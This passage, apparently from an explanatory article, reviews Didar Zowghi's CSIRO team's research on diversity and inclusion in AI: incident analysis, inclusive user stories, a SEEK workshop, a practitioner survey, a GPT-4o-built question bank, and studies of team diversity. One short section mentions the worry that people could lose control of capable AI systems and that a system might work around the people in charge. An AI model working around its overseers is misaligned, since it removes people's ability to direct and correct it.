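In the same interview, she linked her commitment to diversity and inclusion to discrimination she had met over her religion, gender and race.

### Could AI teach people to be inclusive?

Zowghi warns about AI but is also hopeful about it. She told Donnellan in September 2022 that many AI systems pose little or no risk and can help with social problems, and that she dreams of a day when AI is so fair and inclusive that people can learn from it how to practise inclusion themselves. Her team has since adopted this idea, and its home page, CSIRO's *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a cycle in which diverse people improve AI and AI in turn helps people understand diversity.

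This seems at odds with her account of how AI systems learn human prejudice. In 2022 she answered that they should learn the best of what humanity has to offer, not the worst. But people disagree about what is best. She and Bano wrote in 2026 that AI systems often reproduce mainly Western values even when they work in other languages. An AI system that teaches inclusion could easily do the same and present one culture's idea of good behaviour as everybody's. To avoid that, its developers would have to consult widely before they built it, so people would still have to do the work of inclusion that she asks of them now.

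### What she means by safety

According to the notes to the 2025 podcast, Zowghi sees equity and inclusion as safety issues. She prefers "move fast and fix things" to the old Facebook motto "move fast and break things", and wants organisations to understand a problem before they look for an AI solution.

The harms she has in mind come mostly from unfair or mistaken decisions by AI systems. She and da Rimini list undeserved bad credit ratings, lost chances in education and work, wrong diagnoses and unwarranted arrests. It is reasonable to call these safety problems. A medical system that works well for most patients but misses a disease in one ethnic group is unsafe for that group.

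Many AI researchers also use "safety" to refer to the worry that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems. Zowghi does not discuss this danger in the 2023 chapter, her two interviews of 2022 or the article of August 2026. She comes closest in H6, where she and da Rimini cite Stanford researchers who want a "human in charge" and not just a human in the loop, meaning that AI should assist people and leave decisions to them. H6 has no advice on what to do if a system works around the people in charge.

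Others at CSIRO do take up that problem. CSIRO published *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026) three days before Bano and Zowghi's article came out. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Zowghi's work bears on an earlier step, deciding whose goals those should be.

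## What have she and her collaborators found about diversity and inclusion in AI?

Most of the AI practitioners whom Zowghi's team surveyed think that diverse data and diverse teams reduce bias, but fewer than half said that their organisations audit their data for it. The team has done one other study of how people work in practice, a set of interviews at one company. It has also reviewed other people's research and sorted public reports of AI going wrong. The team has built two tools, a way of writing requirements and a bank of questions, but none of its studies shows that using either one makes an AI system fairer.

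### The collaborators

Muneera Bano, Zowghi's former student and now the team's co-lead, completed her PhD at UTS in 2015, according to CSIRO. Vincenzo Gervasi has been an honorary associate of UTS since 2004. He had worked with Zowghi on the logic of changing requirements, and brought expertise in using software to analyse requirements written in ordinary language. Francesca da Rimini had studied user involvement with Zowghi and Bano before co-writing the definition and guidelines.

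Rifat Ara Shams and Sidra Malik seem to have started working with Zowghi only at Data61. Shams, who finished a PhD at Monash University in 2022, had a background in human values in software engineering. She led the literature review, the analysis of AI incidents and the work on the question bank. Malik led the survey.

### What goes wrong, and for whom

The team started by reviewing other researchers' work. For *Challenges and Solutions in AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano searched digital libraries, conference proceedings and the reference lists of relevant papers, and kept 48 papers from 2017 to 2022. They extracted 55 challenges in making AI diverse and inclusive, and 33 solutions. They also found 24 challenges in using AI to make other settings more inclusive, and 23 solutions. Gender received more attention in these papers than race, ethnicity or language, and health received more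 than any other field.

The three researchers left "bias" and "fairness" out of their search terms because adding "bias" or "fairness" raised the results in one library from 92 to 669,305. This kept the review manageable, but it makes the gaps they found hard to interpret. For example, they list law and banking among the neglected fields. Researchers had argued for years about algorithms that courts and lenders use, but mostly under the heading of fairness, so the search would have missed much of that work. The three also did not test whether the solutions proposed or used in the papers work.

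Zowghi and da Rimini drew on the review for their guidelines, and the team later used the review's list of challenges to build both of its tools.

Next the team looked at real failures. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, took incidents from two public databases that collect reports of harm from AI. They sorted them with four questions:

1. Did the incident affect any people? If not, it has nothing to do with diversity and inclusion.
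2. Does the report mention an attribute such as race, age or disability? If so, the incident is related.
3. If it mentions none, does it describe bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, the researchers need more information.
4. If not, does it hint at an attribute, for example through a victim's name? If so, they again need more information. Otherwise the incident is unrelated.

One report described a 2016 beauty contest judged by software that chose mostly white winners. This incident counts as related to diversity and inclusion at the second question. When the International Baccalaureate replaced its final exams with calculated scores during the pandemic, teachers and students complained of unfairness, but the report named no particular group. The assessment of that incident ends at the third question.

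| Database | Incidents analysed | Related | Unrelated | More information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 551 | 189 (34%) | 282 (51%) | 80 (15%) |
| AIAAIC | 310 | 144 (46%) | 116 (37%) | 50 (16%) |

Race was the most common attribute in both databases, with 78 incidents in the first and 62 in the second. The next most common was gender in the first database and age in the second.

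In the abstract of their study in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) put the share of incidents related to diversity and inclusion at "almost half". That is true of the second database but not of the first, and the share for the two together is 39 per cent. These figures also depend a good deal on judgement. A second researcher independently sorted the first 100 incidents and disagreed with Shams on 26, which they settled by discussion. Later, seven volunteers sorted ten incidents, and all seven agreed with the team on three of them.

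The study also can't show how many incidents a more inclusive process would have prevented, because its second question is only whether an attribute appears in the report, not whether anyone's exclusion caused the harm. Shams and her co-authors called for a proper analysis of causes as the next step. Without one, the figures don't support Zowghi's view that AI systems are biased mainly because of a lack of diversity and inclusion. They do show that many of the harms in public databases involve race, gender or age.

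### Turning guidelines into requirements

A developer who reads that a system should be inclusive still has to work out what to build. Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2023), in *AI for All*, a paper with the same main title as the incident study, proposed using specialised user stories for this. They merged the guidelines and the review's challenges into 23 themes, such as accessibility and demographic data. An analyst goes through the themes and writes stories with four parts. Here is the story about the blind applicant and the hiring tool in that form:

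| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| A person with a particular attribute | As an applicant who is blind, |
| Part of the system, or of the work around it | I want the online form |
| What it should do | to give my screen reader a name for every field |
| Reason | so that I can apply without help. |

The story must also pass two checks. First, it must mention a protected attribute in describing either the person or what the system should do. "As an applicant, I want the form to load quickly" is a sensible requirement, but it mentions no protected attribute, so it belongs elsewhere. The attribute can be a majority's or a minority's, because Bano and her co-authors wanted both groups' needs on the list. Second, the project's owner must control what has to change. The company can fix its form, but it can't promise that every school will teach blind students to use a screen reader. The screen-reader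 example passes both checks, and a tester can verify it by opening the form with a screen reader.

Four researchers with expertise in requirements engineering, AI ethics and diversity tried the method on two example systems. One recognised employees' faces at an office door and logged their hours, and the other took spoken commands from hospital staff. After each exercise, the team gave the same material to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, and compared its results with their own.

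For the office system, the researchers thought of a smoker who goes in and out all day, a firefighter in heavy uniform and a woman with burns on half her face. GPT-4's stories stayed closer to familiar categories such as race, religion and disability. For the hospital system, the researchers wrote about stammers, accents and noisy wards, while GPT-4's stories included a warning when a drug might conflict with a patient's religious beliefs. Bano and colleagues concluded that people and the model complement each other. The conclusion is plausible, but they based it on their own reading of the two sets of stories, without independent judges.

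Even experts can write poor requirements in this form. One of their stories asks for face recognition to be "inclusive as much as possible", which nobody could test. In another, a manager wants detailed reports of where team members go during working hours. The paper files this under the attribute "occupation", but it is hard to see whom the requirement includes, and the smoker might well object to it.

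### What happened at SEEK

The team then took the method to SEEK, a large job site that operates across the Asia-Pacific region. In *Diversity and Inclusion in AI for Recruitment*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2024) described a workshop at SEEK's Melbourne head office, where product owners, data scientists and specialists in responsible AI wrote user stories about two features. One was a badge that tells job seekers when they may be a strong candidate, and the other was a tool that summarises job advertisements.

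Participants in the discussion pointed out that SEEK judged the summaries by how closely they matched ones written by people, so the tool could learn those people's prejudices and still score well. They also said that seeing or not seeing a badge might affect whether someone applies. They recommended that SEEK check who sees the badge by other characteristics as well as gender, and find out how confident minority applicants feel about applying.

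To do that, SEEK would need to know more about its users. Participants said that collecting protected attributes during hiring is legally sensitive, and that voluntary research samples are small and possibly biased. The same difficulty applies to Zowghi and da Rimini's guidelines on demographic data.

The participants, all SEEK employees, wrote stories on behalf of a person with a disability, a recent migrant and a mother returning to work, then voted on which stories mattered most. In the sample Bano and her co-authors published, the story with the most votes came from an imagined employer who wanted summaries that would attract a wide range of candidates. Writing such stories can help developers notice a need they had overlooked, but the exercise did not meet Zowghi and da Rimini's definition of inclusion because no job seekers from outside the company took part.

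About six months later, the researchers interviewed eight participants. Six said the workshop had made them more aware of diversity and inclusion in AI, but only three felt better able to put the ideas into practice. One said their team struggled to fit the work around business priorities when it did not bring in revenue. None of the eight remembered seeing the workshop's notes and recommendations afterwards, which may be one reason so little changed. Seven said they would support a clear company process for applying the guidelines.

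These interviews are the closest the team has come to testing its method at work, but they rely on what participants said about themselves. Bano and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have wanted to be kind about the workshop. Two of the researchers also worked at SEEK. The team did not compare the badge or the summaries before and after, so nobody knows whether job seekers noticed any difference.

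### What practitioners believe and do

From October to December 2024, Malik, Bano and Zowghi ran an anonymous online survey to find out whether other organisations had the same trouble. They reported the answers of 61 AI practitioners in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*.

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Diverse and inclusive data reduces bias | 87% |
| Diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias | 67% |
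| My organisation anonymises data or otherwise protects privacy | 62% |
| My organisation audits its datasets for bias | 41% |
| My organisation considers diversity and inclusion after development | 41% |
| My organisation has fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI | 18% |

The survey's main result is the gap between the first row and the fourth. Privacy's lead over auditing also matters, because a company that removes age and sex from its records can't easily audit them for bias.

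Respondents' explanations resemble those given at SEEK. Forty-nine per cent said a lack of full and accurate demographic data made it hard to find diverse datasets. Fifty-four per cent said a lack of clear guidelines was a governance problem, more than a year after Zowghi and da Rimini had published theirs. These respondents may not have known about the guidelines, or may have found them too general to use.

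The survey is small, with 61 respondents recruited through professional networks, mailing lists and social media. Seventy per cent were Asian, and about half had one to five years of experience. Even with a random sample of this size, the 41 per cent figure could easily be off by 12 points in either direction. The gap between 87 and 41 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to the whole industry.

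The breakdowns into smaller groups are much weaker. Malik and her co-authors observed that the people who saw little or no benefit in diverse teams were mostly men. There were about six of them, and two thirds were men, the same proportion as in the whole survey.

### A bank of 253 questions

The team's second tool is a list of questions that an organisation can ask about its own AI system, which Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) presented in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*. They wrote 128 questions from the guidelines by hand and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write another 230. After merging and pruning these, they had 223. GPT-4o then generated 395 more from the challenges in the literature review, of which the team kept 15. The last 15 came from an existing question bank on responsible AI.

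| Pillar | Questions | What one of them asks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 57 | Do users, practitioners and subject experts have a say throughout the system's life? |
| Data | 53 | Can people opt out of having their data collected? |
| Process | 92 | Does validation deal with wrongly labelled training data? |
| System | 23 | Does the model's specification record the sources of bias and how the team found them? |
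| Governance | 28 | Is there a policy for collecting and using images of faces and bodies? |

Some of these questions are easy to check. For example, an auditor can see whether the specification lists sources of bias. Others are easy to say yes to without checking, such as whether the system respects "human rights, diversity, and autonomy of individuals". At five minutes a question, a team would need about 21 hours to get through the whole bank, although the researchers expect users to pick the questions that suit their system.

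To evaluate the bank, the researchers used GPT-4o to create 70 fictional people, five for each of 14 jobs, with different ages, backgrounds and employers. They then used the model to generate each person's answers about which questions were relevant to their job and field, whether the bank was useful and educational, and what should change. The answers were favourable, and the researchers reworded seven questions in response.

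This is a weak test, because GPT-4o had written many of the questions it was evaluating. Some of its answers are also odd, such as that machine learning engineers would find none of the questions about the system relevant, while user interface designers would find eleven relevant. The researchers took such results as a sign that the question bank's guidance on systems needed expanding. But real engineers would probably care about at least a few of those questions, so the result may well reflect how GPT-4o portrays engineers.

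The choice of method is surprising because Bano and colleagues had warned two years earlier that GPT-4 lacks the depth of real human experience, and Zowghi has long argued that developers should ask the people concerned. The team was also interested in what language models could do for research that normally depends on people, and CSIRO's *Publications* lists two papers on this from 2023. Invented users are cheaper and quicker to consult than real ones. They can help to catch an unclear question, but they can't show that a company would answer the questions honestly or change its system afterwards. Shams and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet tried the bank on a real AI project, and planned to do so in several industries.

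By February 2026, the journal *AI and Ethics* had accepted an article on the bank, and Shams had moved to Monash University. Data61 released a sample of 25 questions with *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026). Anyone who wants the other 228 has to contact Zowghi or Bano, although the team had said in 2025 that it planned to make the whole bank openly available.

### Do diverse teams build fairer software?

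Any team can use either tool, but Zowghi and da Rimini also want the teams to be diverse. Two studies from March 2026 looked at whether this helps. Neither involved Data61, but they are not independent of each other because they share two authors, Ronnie de Souza Santos and Cleyton Magalhães.

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, ran an experiment with 54 software students in 27 random pairs. Each pair rated 24 user stories for an AI system that helps a bank decide on loans, where 4 meant high priority and 1 meant the bank should not build the feature. Eight stories promoted fairness, eight were neutral, and eight put fairness at risk, such as one that singled out applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The researchers then compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 in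 which both were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky stories rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair stories given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes, such as giving a risky story top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs were better at rejecting risky features but less keen on fair ones. Both differences could arise if those pairs gave lower ratings in general. The combined advantage is less than half a story per pair, and the researchers considered the sample too small to test whether such gaps could be due to chance. The title of their paper is therefore much too strong. The pairs may also have differed in other ways, such as gender or race, and the students rated features without building anything.

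For the other study, *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Maria Teresa Baldassarre and Magalhães gathered accounts from 25 professionals about their work on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. They identified six ways diversity helped, including spotting bias, encouraging empathy and widening the range of solutions a team considers. Having a deaf colleague led one team to rethink how people would interact with its system. Other participants said women on their teams had noticed features designed around men's experiences.

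These examples help explain how a diverse team could produce a better system. But de Souza Santos and colleagues set out to learn what role diversity plays in finding and reducing bias, and that focus may have encouraged people to remember successes. They did not measure the fairness of the four systems or compare them with systems built by less diverse teams.

The example of the deaf colleague is good evidence for hiring more widely, because one person's experience changed a design that others had taken for granted. It doesn't show that the team could then skip talking to deaf users, a shortcut that Zowghi and da Rimini warn against in their guidelines.
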